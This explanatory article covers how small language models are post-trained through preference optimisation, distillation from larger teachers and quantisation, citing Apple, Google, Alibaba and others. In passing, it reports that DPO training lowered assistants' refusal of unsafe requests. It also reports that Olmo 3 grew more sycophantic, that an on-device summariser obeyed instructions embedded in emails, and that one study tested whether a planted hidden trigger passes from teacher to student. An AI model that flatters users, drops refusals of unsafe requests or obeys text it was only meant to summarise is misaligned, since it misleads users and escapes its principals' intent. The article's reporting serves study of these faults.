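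Displacement made two assistants refuse unsafe requests less often after training meant to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two answers per request, and for more than 70% of requests both were refusals. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Using a model's own answers therefore does not prevent displacement.

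One fix adds the instruction-tuning loss on the chosen answer, which directly raises its probability. Another filters out pairs whose two answers are too similar. Both prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusals further than the extra loss did. Keeping 15% also worked, but the refusal rate fell again with larger shares, so the filter has to discard most of the data a developer has paid for.

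*DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test prompts as well as training prompts, and also attributes it to pairs of similar answers. Such pairs are common because datasets such as UltraFeedback collect several language models' answers to the same prompt. Still, many assistants have improved with DPO, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often harmless in general instruction following. A developer can check for displacement by tracking the chosen answers' log-probabilities, since the loss doesn't show it.

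### Keeping the best of several answers

Rejection sampling trains a model on its highest-scoring answers, without explicitly training it against the others. For example, if a model writes four summaries and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the developer adds the first to the instruction-tuning data and discards the rest.

Choosing the best of $N$ answers changes the policy by a predictable amount. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. If repeated answers are rare, picking the best of $N$ multiplies that answer's probability by $N p^{N-1}$. With four samples, the top answer becomes four times as likely, a middling one half as likely, and one that beats only a quarter of the others about a sixteenth as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, $\ln N + (N-1)\ln p$, over the selected answers.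 The average of $\ln p$ for those answers is $-1/N$, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

| Samples per prompt | Average rank of the best (percentile) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98 | 3.17 |

The number of samples grows much faster than the divergence from the reference model. The divergence is smaller when answers repeat. If the reference model writes a precise summary with probability 0.2 and a vague one otherwise, the best of four samples is precise 59% of the time, and the divergence is 0.36 nats instead of the 0.64 it would be without repeats.

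A phone could sample $N$ answers to each request and show the best, but it would need a reward model and $N$ times the computation. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy to produce the best-of-$N$ answer in a single attempt. It shows that best-of-$N$ sampling is the optimum of a KL-penalised objective with penalty weight $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. The reward in this objective is essentially $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a random answer from the original policy scores no higher than the given answer. This reward depends only on how answers rank, so rescaling the reward model's scores has no effect. It also falls steeply for the worst answers, so it discourages bad answers more than it encourages excellent ones.

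BOND minimises a mixture of two KL divergences between the policy and the best-of-$N$ distribution. When the best-of-$N$ distribution is the first argument, the loss amounts to instruction tuning on the selected answers, as in rejection sampling, and the policy spreads over all of them. When the policy is the first argument, training uses a policy gradient, and the policy concentrates on the most likely good answers. In a test on news summaries with $N = 8$, an equal mixture reduced both divergences and raised the answers' ranks about as much as the policy gradient alone.

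BOND can work in rounds to avoid drawing many samples at once. In each round, the policy learns to produce the better of two answers from the previous round's policy, so two rounds reach the best of four and five rounds reach the best of 32. When Google DeepMind applied BOND to its Gemma models, it got higher rewards than standard reinforcement learning did for the same drift. However, BOND is an online method because it keeps sampling from the policy during training, whereas a developer can do rejection sampling once and store the results.

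Apple used nearly all of these methods for its 2024 models. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple trained separate models in each round with rejection sampling, DPO or IPO, and online reinforcement learning. Raters then compared answers from the best of them, and Apple updated its reward model before the next round. By distilling from the whole committee of models, Apple combined the strength of negative-example methods in mathematics with rejection sampling's strength in writing and instruction following.

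Apple doesn't explain why the methods' strengths differ. One possible reason is that a wrong solution often departs from a right one at a particular step, so comparing the two shows what to avoid. But a rejected email may still be good, and training the model to make it less likely can suppress wording that users would have liked.

### Fixed pairs against fresh answers

The main theoretical objection to DPO is that its preference pairs may not cover the answers the model tends to give. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and that an answer absent from the pairs gets no signal. If other models wrote the pairs, a small assistant's own typical mistakes may be missing from them. For example, if it tends to end summaries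 with an invented reply, and no pair includes one, nothing in the data teaches it to stop. Rafailov and colleagues recommend first tuning the model on the chosen answers, so that it at least starts close to the text in the pairs.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared online and offline training on policies with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, used in place of human raters, labelled pairs of answers in four datasets. The offline policies were trained directly on these pairs. The online policies generated new answers, which were judged by a preference model trained on the same pairs. Both used the IPO loss, so the main difference was where the answers came from. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best results were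 higher on all four datasets. Poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain this, because the researchers tried many settings for them and only one for the online runs.

They then tested coverage as an explanation. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained a new policy offline. This policy saw the same answers in a different order, but on three of the four datasets it did little better than the ordinary offline policies. Training offline on better answers, taken from a finished online policy, improved only slightly on the starting model. Data close to what the starting policy would write did help. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to be perfectly up to date.

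The offline policies were trained to rank pairs of answers and did it well, getting 60% to 70% of the pairs right, while the online policies stayed below 50%. The online policies still wrote better answers, so learning to tell good answers from bad is evidently different from learning to write good ones.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how recent a model's training answers need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own answers and varied how many updates passed before the latest version wrote new ones. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored them. The last two columns show scores from tests judged by OpenAI models.

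| Training | New answers | MATH-500 (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9 | | |
| DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved roughly half of the possible gain, even though the preference pairs came from the model's own starting version. Most of the rest came from generating new answers with the updated model during training, and the choice between DPO and GRPO made much less difference. A developer can therefore keep DPO's simple loss and generate answers in batches. In chat, however, training was unstable when the answers were refreshed only every 100 updates.

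The chat scores probably overstate the gains. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and the online models' answers grew longer, though AlpacaEval corrects for length. The online DPO model trained only on chat also dropped from 47.4% to 35.0% on MATH-500. In the mathematics runs, the chosen answers did not lose much probability and adding the instruction-tuning loss did not help, so displacement may be less of a problem when the model keeps generating new answers during training.

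### Results from 0.5 to 4 billion parameters

The best controlled evidence for phone-sized models comes from mathematics. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using the same code and learning rate for every method. The preference pairs came from the models' own answers. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides each log-probability by the answer's length.

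| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| Instruction tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| Online (a form of GRPO) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run |

At 0.5 billion parameters, online training took 46 times as much compute as the offline methods and did slightly worse than DPO. At 1.5 billion, it scored 9 points higher than DPO. Li attributes this to the larger model solving enough problems by itself to learn from its successes. At 3 billion, instruction tuning beat DPO again, but those scores mostly reflect answer format. The untrained model solved 62.9% of problems, but only 10.7% counted because the other correct answers were in the wrong format.

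Li also trained 20 versions of the DPO loss at 1.5 billion parameters, five times each. None was significantly better than the original, and only SimPO was significantly worse. The others may still differ from the original, since results for plain DPO varied by about 2 points between runs. The leading variant's 4.1-point advantage would have been significant in a single comparison, but not under the much stricter threshold that 19 comparisons require. The differences between methods nearly disappeared outside the training task. On harder competition problems, the five main methods scored within 0.54 points of each other.

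Other results from small models are mixed. *StatLLaMA* (2026) reports several problems with GRPO and a much better balance of abilities with DPO in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model specialised in statistics. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found that DPO added only small, task-dependent gains to good instruction tuning in a model the size of GPT-2. In Han and Zhang's experiments at half a billion parameters, leave-one-out scored higher than DPO when it used a capable reward model, but well below DPO when it used either of two weaker reward models.

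These results suggest that online training is worth the extra effort in a small model if the reward is reliable and the model sometimes succeeds unaided. If the only available reward model is poor, training on fixed preference pairs is safer. None of these small-model studies used human judges, so they provide little evidence about which method users would prefer.

### What small open models use

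Developers of small open models commonly train them on preference pairs, but in different ways. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters for phones and other devices. After instruction tuning, Liquid AI applies a length-normalised form of preference optimisation and then merges models. Plain DPO adds up log-ratios over all of an answer's tokens, so a long answer can create a large gap just because of its length. Dividing by length removes that effect. The 2.6-billion-parameter model scores 79.6% on IFEval. SimPO also normalises by length and does poorly at small scale, but it removes the reference model too, so its results don't contradict Liquid AI's choice.

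Hugging Face's SmolLM2 assistants, the smallest of which has 135 million parameters, were also trained with DPO. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) gives this as the reason for starting from the base models instead. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes Mistral's use of online DPO, in which a reward model scores answers the model generates during training. For models that reason before answering, this is the last stage of training, and Mistral removes the reasoning before scoring so that the reward depends only on what the user would read.

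The Allen Institute for AI discloses the most about its pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses delta learning, which assumes that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is. When imitating certain answers no longer improved the model, the developers made those answers useful again by pairing them with much worse ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the pairs used for the 7-billion-parameter model. In 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. A GPT model judged another 125,000, and 10,000 covered longer conversations.

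In the first group, the larger model's answer is automatically marked as preferred, without anyone comparing the two answers. This training uses no human feedback, and it teaches whatever distinguishes the two models, including unwanted traits. Olmo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and it was higher with the delta-learning pairs alone than with the GPT-judged pairs alone.

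Preference pairs that match a stronger model's response with a weaker model's do not reliably help a model as small as 1 billion parameters. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), pairs from single combinations of a stronger and a weaker generator left the benchmark average of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model almost unchanged, with a mean change of −0.14%. In another of the paper's tests, mixing pairs from many combinations produced an average gain of 1.45%, compared with 0.55% for a typical single combination.

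## Distillation: how preferences learned by large models reach small ones

Companies that own a large assistant usually use it to help train a small one. They train the large model on people's preferences, then train the small model to imitate it. This second step is called distillation, where the large model is the teacher and the small one is the student.

One reason to distil preferences from a large model is cost. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen et al., 2026) argues that most small models run on organisations' own hardware are never trained beyond instruction tuning, because human labels are expensive and a reliable reward model is hard to build and maintain. Apple and Google have already paid for human labels and reward models to train their large models, and distillation lets them reuse that investment for small ones.

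The other reason is that a teacher can give a signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning gives one score to the whole answer, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out. For a 200-token summary, that is 200 numbers instead of one. The difference matters most for weak models. A student that fails every attempt at a problem learns nothing from leave-one-out, but a teacher can still mark which tokens were unlikely to lead to a solution.

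### Apple's teaching committee

Apple's 2024 on-device model learned from larger models even before instruction tuning. According to the 2024 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, Apple started from a 6.4-billion-parameter model and cut down its layers to get a 3-billion-parameter one. In the main stage of base training, the target for each token gave a weight of 0.9 to the teacher model's most likely token and 0.1 to the token that actually came next. If the text said "Thursday" and the teacher's most likely token was "Friday", the loss was −0.9 ln π(Friday) − 0.1 ln π(Thursday). Training on these targets raised scores by about 5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and by about 3% on school-level word problems. It didn't help in the next stage of base training, so Apple left it out there.

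Human preferences came in later, through Apple's teaching committee, a group of models that included instruction-tuned models, models trained by different preference methods, and the best models from earlier rounds. Each member generated several answers to each prompt. The newest reward model, trained on the latest human comparisons, picked the best answer to each prompt from the whole pool, and the student trained on it.

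Using different members as teachers for different kinds of prompt can give the student better answers to learn from than Apple would have got by using only the best member. Suppose one member's answers average a reward of 0.9 on mathematics and 0.5 on emails, while another's average 0.5 and 0.8 on the same prompts. With equal numbers of each kind, the first member is the better single teacher, with an average of 0.70. Taking the mathematics answers from the first member and the emails from the second raises the average to 0.85.

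Apple trained its final on-device model on more than a million answers from the committee. Apple doesn't explain why its small models gained so much from extra prompts when its large ones depended more on quality. A small model may need examples closer to each request because it is less able than a large one to generalize from a few good examples. Distillation can supply more examples without extra work from raters, because a reward model chooses the answers.

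A teacher model can also correct a fault that only the student has. When Apple built its summarising feature, the on-device model tended to obey instructions or answer questions inside an email instead of summarising it. Apple's server model didn't do this, so Apple searched for inputs likely to cause the problem, had the server model summarise them, and added the results to the small model's training data. Apple kept about one in ten of the server model's summaries, filtering them first with rules on length, format and point of view, then with models that checked harder criteria, such as whether the source supported the summary.

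### Learning from answers, from probabilities and from the student's own text

In sequence-level distillation, the teacher generates whole answers and the student trains on them with the ordinary instruction-tuning loss. Apple's committee works this way. The student's developer needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher can be a model that another company runs on its servers.

Token-level distillation also uses the teacher's probabilities. At each position, the student trains towards the teacher's whole distribution over the next token:

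$$L = -\sum_{v} \pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\ln \pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ is the student. If the teacher starts a summary with "Moved" 50% of the time and "Rescheduled" 30% of the time, the student is trained to match those probabilities. Instruction tuning on a single answer that starts with "Moved" would instead steer the student away from "Rescheduled".

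The teacher's probabilities take up a lot of space. Google's Gemma models have a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so a full record would hold that many numbers for each token of text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that in base training, Google samples 256 tokens at each position in proportion to the teacher's probabilities, sets the other probabilities to zero and rescales, which leaves about a thousandth of the numbers.

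Teacher and student also need matching vocabularies, which can take some care even within one model family. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) distilled the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 into the 1-billion-parameter version. The teacher had 64 more output slots than the student, so its probabilities had to be rescaled over the shared tokens.

A student that trains only on a teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answer and the teacher assign a probability to each token in it. In a common version, the advantage of a token is

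$$A_t = \ln \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \ln \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training then follows the policy gradient with this advantage. Suppose the student summarises the email about the meeting as "Meeting moves to Friday":

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.22 |
| moves | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| to | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
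| Friday | 0.30 | 0.01 | −3.40 |

Almost all of the correction falls on the wrong day. Leave-one-out would have given all four tokens the same advantage.

*Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu and NVIDIA among the companies that use this version. Developers often combine methods. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), for example, a 4-billion-parameter student first trains on both the text and the probabilities of 20,000 of the teacher's solutions. The student then writes four answers to each of 50,000 new prompts, and the teacher scores them.

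### Forward and reverse KL

The two stages of that recipe lower the KL divergence between the teacher $\pi_T$ and the student $\pi_S$ in opposite directions. Training on the teacher's answers lowers the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$, and on-policy distillation lowers the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)$.

Suppose a prompt has three possible summaries. Two are good and differ only in wording, and the third gives the wrong day. The teacher's probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A student with too little capacity to copy these exactly might end up as one of the following:

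| Student | Good summary 1 | Good summary 2 | Wrong day | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Narrow | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the broad student and reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. Forward KL averages over what the teacher writes, so it heavily penalises a student that almost never produces an answer the teacher often gives. The narrow student almost never writes the second good summary, which adds 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.02), or 1.57, to its forward KL. Reverse KL averages over what the student writes, so it penalises text that the teacher would rarely produce. The broad student's wrong summaries add 0.33 × ln(0.33/0.02), or 0.93, to its reverse KL.

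The narrow student would make the better assistant, since it names the wrong day one time in 50 instead of one time in three, but it nearly always uses the same wording. Reverse KL isn't always lower for the narrow student, however. If the teacher gave the wrong day 5% of the time and split the rest equally between the correct wordings, the reverse KL would be 0.39 for the broad student and 0.59 for the narrow one. A student that could match the teacher exactly would score zero in both directions, so the choice of direction matters most when the student is much smaller than the teacher.

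### Gemma, Qwen3 and Apple's third generation

Google distils its small Gemma 3 models during base training and again afterwards, when they learn from a large instruction-tuned teacher that Google doesn't name. They then go through reinforcement learning with improved versions of methods that include BOND, which trains a model to match its own best-of-$N$ answers. Some of the rewards come from reward models trained on human feedback, whose weights Google averages, so the small models go through RLHF in the strict sense as well as distillation. Other rewards come from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems.

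Google also tested how large a teacher should be. Earlier studies had often found that a small student learns better from a smaller teacher. Google saw the same in short base-training runs, but the larger teacher was better in longer ones. It suspects that a weaker teacher acts as regularisation, which helps only when training is short.

The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 75.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model scored 55.6%. Google had also changed the training data, architecture and rewards, and had already distilled some of the previous generation's models, so the improvement can't be attributed to distillation alone.

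The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives much less detail about Gemma 4, whose two smallest models are the basis of Gemini Nano 4. Google used "a similar post-training approach as in Gemma 3" and added a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Google reports human comparisons with rival models only for the 26- and 31-billion-parameter models, not for the phone-sized ones.

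Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest figures on training compute. It compares reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on a teacher's answers. The scores below are for the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 64 attempts (%) | GPU-hours |
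|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 90.0 | |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a larger gain for a tenth of the computing time. That time doesn't include training the teacher, which a company would have to pay for unless it already had one. Alibaba also emphasises that only distillation increased the number of problems the model could solve when given 64 attempts at each. However, each of the two competitions tested has only 30 problems, so the rises from 90.0% to 93.3% on one and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the other each represent one more problem solved.

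Apple's 2026 models are the least documented, and Apple's overview of their training doesn't mention distillation. *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026) reported that Apple and Google developed them with the technologies behind Gemini. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Apple distilled the whole family from unspecified Gemini models. It quotes Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, describing the models as "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) similarly distinguishes between using Gemini models and running Gemini on an iPhone.

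None of these accounts specifies whether Apple used Gemini's answers, its token probabilities or both, but the tokenizer offers one clue. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) examined the larger on-device model from the outside and found that its tokenizer has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, which shares its tokenizer with Gemini 2.0. A common vocabulary would make token-level distillation from a Gemini model straightforward, though Apple could have adopted it for other reasons.

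In June, Apple promised a technical report for "later this summer". It had apparently not appeared by 25 October, when Simon wrote that Apple had published no model card for the larger model and that outsiders had to work out most of its design themselves. Outsiders therefore don't know how much of the new models' behaviour comes from Apple's raters and how much from Google's.

### When the student's own answers mislead the teacher

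Several studies from 2026 complicate the case for on-policy distillation. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the student has to keep writing new answers during training. In their alternative, the student writes one set of answers before training starts, and the teacher scores them once. The fixed answers gave better results in 14 of 17 teacher-student pairs, by up to 13.6 percentage points, and were at most 2.6 points behind in the other three. They also made training up to 11.4 times as fast.

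The outcome depended on how similar the two models were at the start. Zhao and colleagues measured how much the two models' lists of the 64 most likely next tokens overlapped at each position. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student and a 30-billion-parameter teacher, the overlap was 62.5%. On-policy distillation raised the student's average score on four mathematics competitions from 18.3% to 44.9%, while training on the fixed answers raised it to 57.4%, close to the teacher's 62.1%. In a pair from NVIDIA with an overlap of 89.3%, both methods reached 74.1%.

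This seems to contradict the experiments on preference training, where models did better when they kept generating new answers. In those experiments, a reward model or a program scored each finished answer. Here the teacher scores each token given everything the student has written so far, and the further the student strays, the less that text resembles what the teacher would write. Zhao and colleagues found that answers grew longer during on-policy training, which made the problem worse. The student's own answers still mattered, since replacing them with the teacher's lowered scores, but they didn't have to be recent.

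Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, explain both the successes and the failures by treating the teacher as a reward model. The reverse KL can be written as

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_S}\big[\ln \pi_T(y \mid x)\big] + H(\pi_S)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the student's answers are. Lowering the reverse KL is thus reinforcement learning with the teacher's log-probability as the reward and a bonus for variety. The teacher may be a good writer and still a poor judge of the student's text.

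In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter student improved from 20.9% to 37.1% on competition mathematics. In another, a 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The loss fell as smoothly as in the first run, but by the end 99.4% of the student's answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The teacher's own answers hit the limit only 2.1% of the time and were never severely repetitive. Before training began, the teacher had already given its highest advantages to the student's longest and most repetitive answers, probably because any language model gives a high probability to a sentence that has already appeared three times.

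Leaving out answers that hit the limit raised average accuracy by 3.08 points. Instruction tuning on the teacher's answers before distillation also helped, although Zhao and colleagues found that it lowered their students' final scores. The results probably differ because Cui and colleagues' student was a base model that solved 0.2% of the problems, while Zhao and colleagues began with models that already followed instructions.

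Cui and colleagues also looked for problems that a student could solve only after distillation. They found none after taking up to 1,024 samples from the original student and checking the derivations by hand. The original student solved 73 problems at least once. The distilled versions solved 65 and 63 of them, but their attempts succeeded much more often. This makes the extra problem in each of Alibaba's tests look more like chance than a new ability, although the models and teachers were different.

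Another problem is that the teacher's guidance can become less useful towards the end of a long answer. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues examined how clearly a teacher distinguishes between the tokens a small student is likely to write next. If the teacher gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.02, the gap in log-probability is 3.8. If it gives them 0.30 and 0.25, the gap is 0.18 and the student learns little from the ranking. These gaps shrank towards the end of long answers, even though teacher and student still disagreed there. The researchers therefore stopped training on each answer at the sentence where the gap dropped. This raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average from 36.8% to 40.1%, and stopping at random points worked less well. Zhao and colleagues got their best results from training on whole answers, but their fixed answers were shorter.

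Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with solutions thousands of tokens long. The faults build up with length, so they have little chance to develop in a one-sentence summary. The findings apply more directly to assistants that reason before they answer, as the small Gemma 4 models can.

### Whether a distilled student has had human feedback

A student model can learn to write what people prefer without training on any human labels. Under a strict definition, this counts as RLHF only if the student itself goes through reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to human comparisons. Under a broad definition, a practical test is whether the student would have turned out differently if the raters had preferred other answers.

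| Model | What the student trains on | Where human comparisons enter |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's 2024 on-device model | The committee's best answers | In training most of the committee and in the reward model that picks each answer |
| Gemma 3 | A teacher's outputs, then reinforcement learning | In some of the student's own rewards, and probably in the teacher's training |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | A teacher's probabilities for the student's answers | At most in the teacher's training |
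| Kou and colleagues' students | Their own rankings of their answers | At most in the teacher's training |

Apple's model passes the practical test easily, because different preferences would have produced different teachers and a different choice among their answers.

The method of Kou and colleagues is the hardest case. The teacher writes one answer to each prompt. The student writes several of its own, scores them using the teacher's answer as an example of a good one, then trains on the resulting ranking with DPO or a form of GRPO. For 10,000 prompts with eight candidates each, the teacher writes 10,000 answers instead of judging 80,000. The researchers report better results than from imitating the teacher or using it as a judge. This is preference optimisation, but any human preferences reach the student only through the wording of the teacher's answers. If the teacher had no training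 on human preferences, the student has had no human feedback in either sense.

The mathematics of RLHF gives a reason to think that preferences can survive distillation. For any policy $\pi$, the RLHF objective equals a constant minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the policy that maximizes the objective. If the teacher were $\pi^*$, a student that reduced its reverse KL from the teacher would raise the same objective, which includes the reward fitted to human preferences, without using the reward model. The only difference from running RLHF on the student directly would be that the penalty measures drift from the teacher's reference model instead of the student's. Real teachers only approach the optimum and also go through other kinds of training, so the equivalence is approximate.

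Raters who compare a large model's answers never see the mistakes that only the small model makes. For example, preference pairs from Apple's server model would not have shown a summariser obeying instructions in the email it was meant to summarise. Developers have to find such faults by testing the small model itself.

### Faults that pass from teacher to student

The best-documented inherited fault is the sycophancy that Olmo 3 picked up from preference pairs contrasting a large Qwen3 model's answers with a tiny one's. Students can also learn to identify themselves as their teacher. Google removes "mistaken self-identification data" from the post-training data of both Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. It doesn't name the source of these examples, but a teacher's answers are an obvious candidate, since answers that include the teacher's name train the student to give the same name.

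A small model is more likely to hallucinate if its teacher is large. A large model's answers contain many facts that a small student doesn't know, and experiments on instruction tuning have shown that learning unfamiliar facts makes a model less accurate on the facts it already knew. This can happen even when all the teacher's answers are correct. To reduce hallucination, Google includes training examples that hedge, refuse, or attribute claims to text in the prompt, and it found that these improved factual accuracy without lowering other scores.

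Using several teacher models doesn't correct the faults of the reward model that selects among their answers. If the reward model overrates long answers, it will select long answers from every teacher, and a student trained on a million of them will learn the same bias.

Some faults come from the software. *Inherited or Learned?*, which studied whether students pick up a hidden trigger planted in the teacher, had to discard an early set of runs because of a loading error. When a saved teacher was reloaded, the library didn't recognise the names of its language weights and filled them in with random numbers without warning. The study then changed the loader to reject missing weights and tested each teacher's behaviour before training a student on it.

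## What compression and task adapters do to the trained behaviour

To fit a trained model on a phone, developers quantise it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Many also add adapters that specialise the model for a task. Both steps can undo some of the earlier training.

### Rounding four weights to four levels

With two bits per weight, each weight can take only four values. The 2025 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* uses the levels −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a scale $s$ that a whole matrix of weights shares. The rounded weight is

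$$\tilde{w} = s\,\big(\mathrm{clamp}(\mathrm{round}(w/s + z),\ q_{\min},\ q_{\max}) - z\big)$$

Setting $z$ to 1.5 and limiting the whole numbers to the range from 0 to 3 gives Apple's four levels. With a scale of 0.2, four invented weights come out as follows:

| Weight | $w/s + 1.5$ | Stored code | Rounded weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 3.05 | 3 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| −0.12 | 0.90 | 1 | −0.1 | +0.02 |
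| 0.05 | 1.75 | 2 | 0.1 | +0.05 |
| −0.44 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.14 |

The last weight has the largest error because it lies outside the range. A scale of 0.29 would reach it, but would round 0.31 up to 0.44.

The network multiplies weights by inputs and adds up the results. If all four inputs are 1, the original weights give −0.20 and the rounded ones give 0.

### Training through the rounding

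In quantisation-aware training (QAT), the model uses rounded weights while it trains, so it can learn to compensate for the rounding errors. Rounding makes this difficult because a small change to a weight often leaves its rounded value unchanged. Raising the third weight from 0.05 to 0.06 still gives 0.1, so the gradient is zero and provides no direction for adjusting the weight.

The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by computing the gradient as if the weights had not been rounded. The program still uses the rounded weights to compute the model's output, and it applies the update to a full-precision copy of the weights.

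Suppose the output should be −0.20, as it was before rounding, and each update lowers all four full-precision weights by 0.02. The first two updates don't change the output. The third takes the third weight from 0.01 to −0.01, so its rounded value flips from 0.1 to −0.1 and the output becomes −0.20. The rounded weight is now further from its original value, but its error cancels the errors in the other weights. Rounding each weight to the nearest level after training would never produce this solution.

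Apple trained its 2025 on-device model through the same stages as the full-precision model, but with fewer steps. Training was smoother with the four balanced levels than with −2, −1, 0 and 1. Apple also turned off weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, so that the model would use the outer levels.

### What Apple's models lost and recovered

Apple compressed its 2024 on-device model after instruction tuning and RLHF, without quantization-aware training (QAT). Most layers stored each weight as a 4-bit index into a table of 16 values, and some layers used only 2 bits per weight. Apple then trained a recovery adapter to restore the quality lost in compression.

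The adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer that computes $Wx$ from its input $x$ now computes

$$Wx + BAx$$

where $W$ stays frozen and training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 3,072 rows and columns, it holds 9.4 million weights. At rank 16, $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns, so together they hold about 98,000 weights, or 1% as many. That is too few to correct every rounding error, but training can use them to correct the errors that most affect the output. Apple's recovery adapters needed about 10 billion tokens of the base-training data, around 0.15% of what the base model had used, followed by post-training data.

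The 2024 edition of *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports compressed models' scores on IFEval, AlpacaEval and the GSM8K word problems as percentages of the uncompressed model's scores. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares the tested model's answers with another model's.

| Version | IFEval | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 bits per weight | 98.4 | 76.7 | 82.2 |
| 3.5 bits, with rank-16 adapter | 98.8 | 94.7 | 92.1 |
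| 3.7 bits per weight | 97.9 | 87.3 | 91.3 |
| 3.7 bits, with rank-16 adapter | 100.6 | 94.8 | 96.0 |

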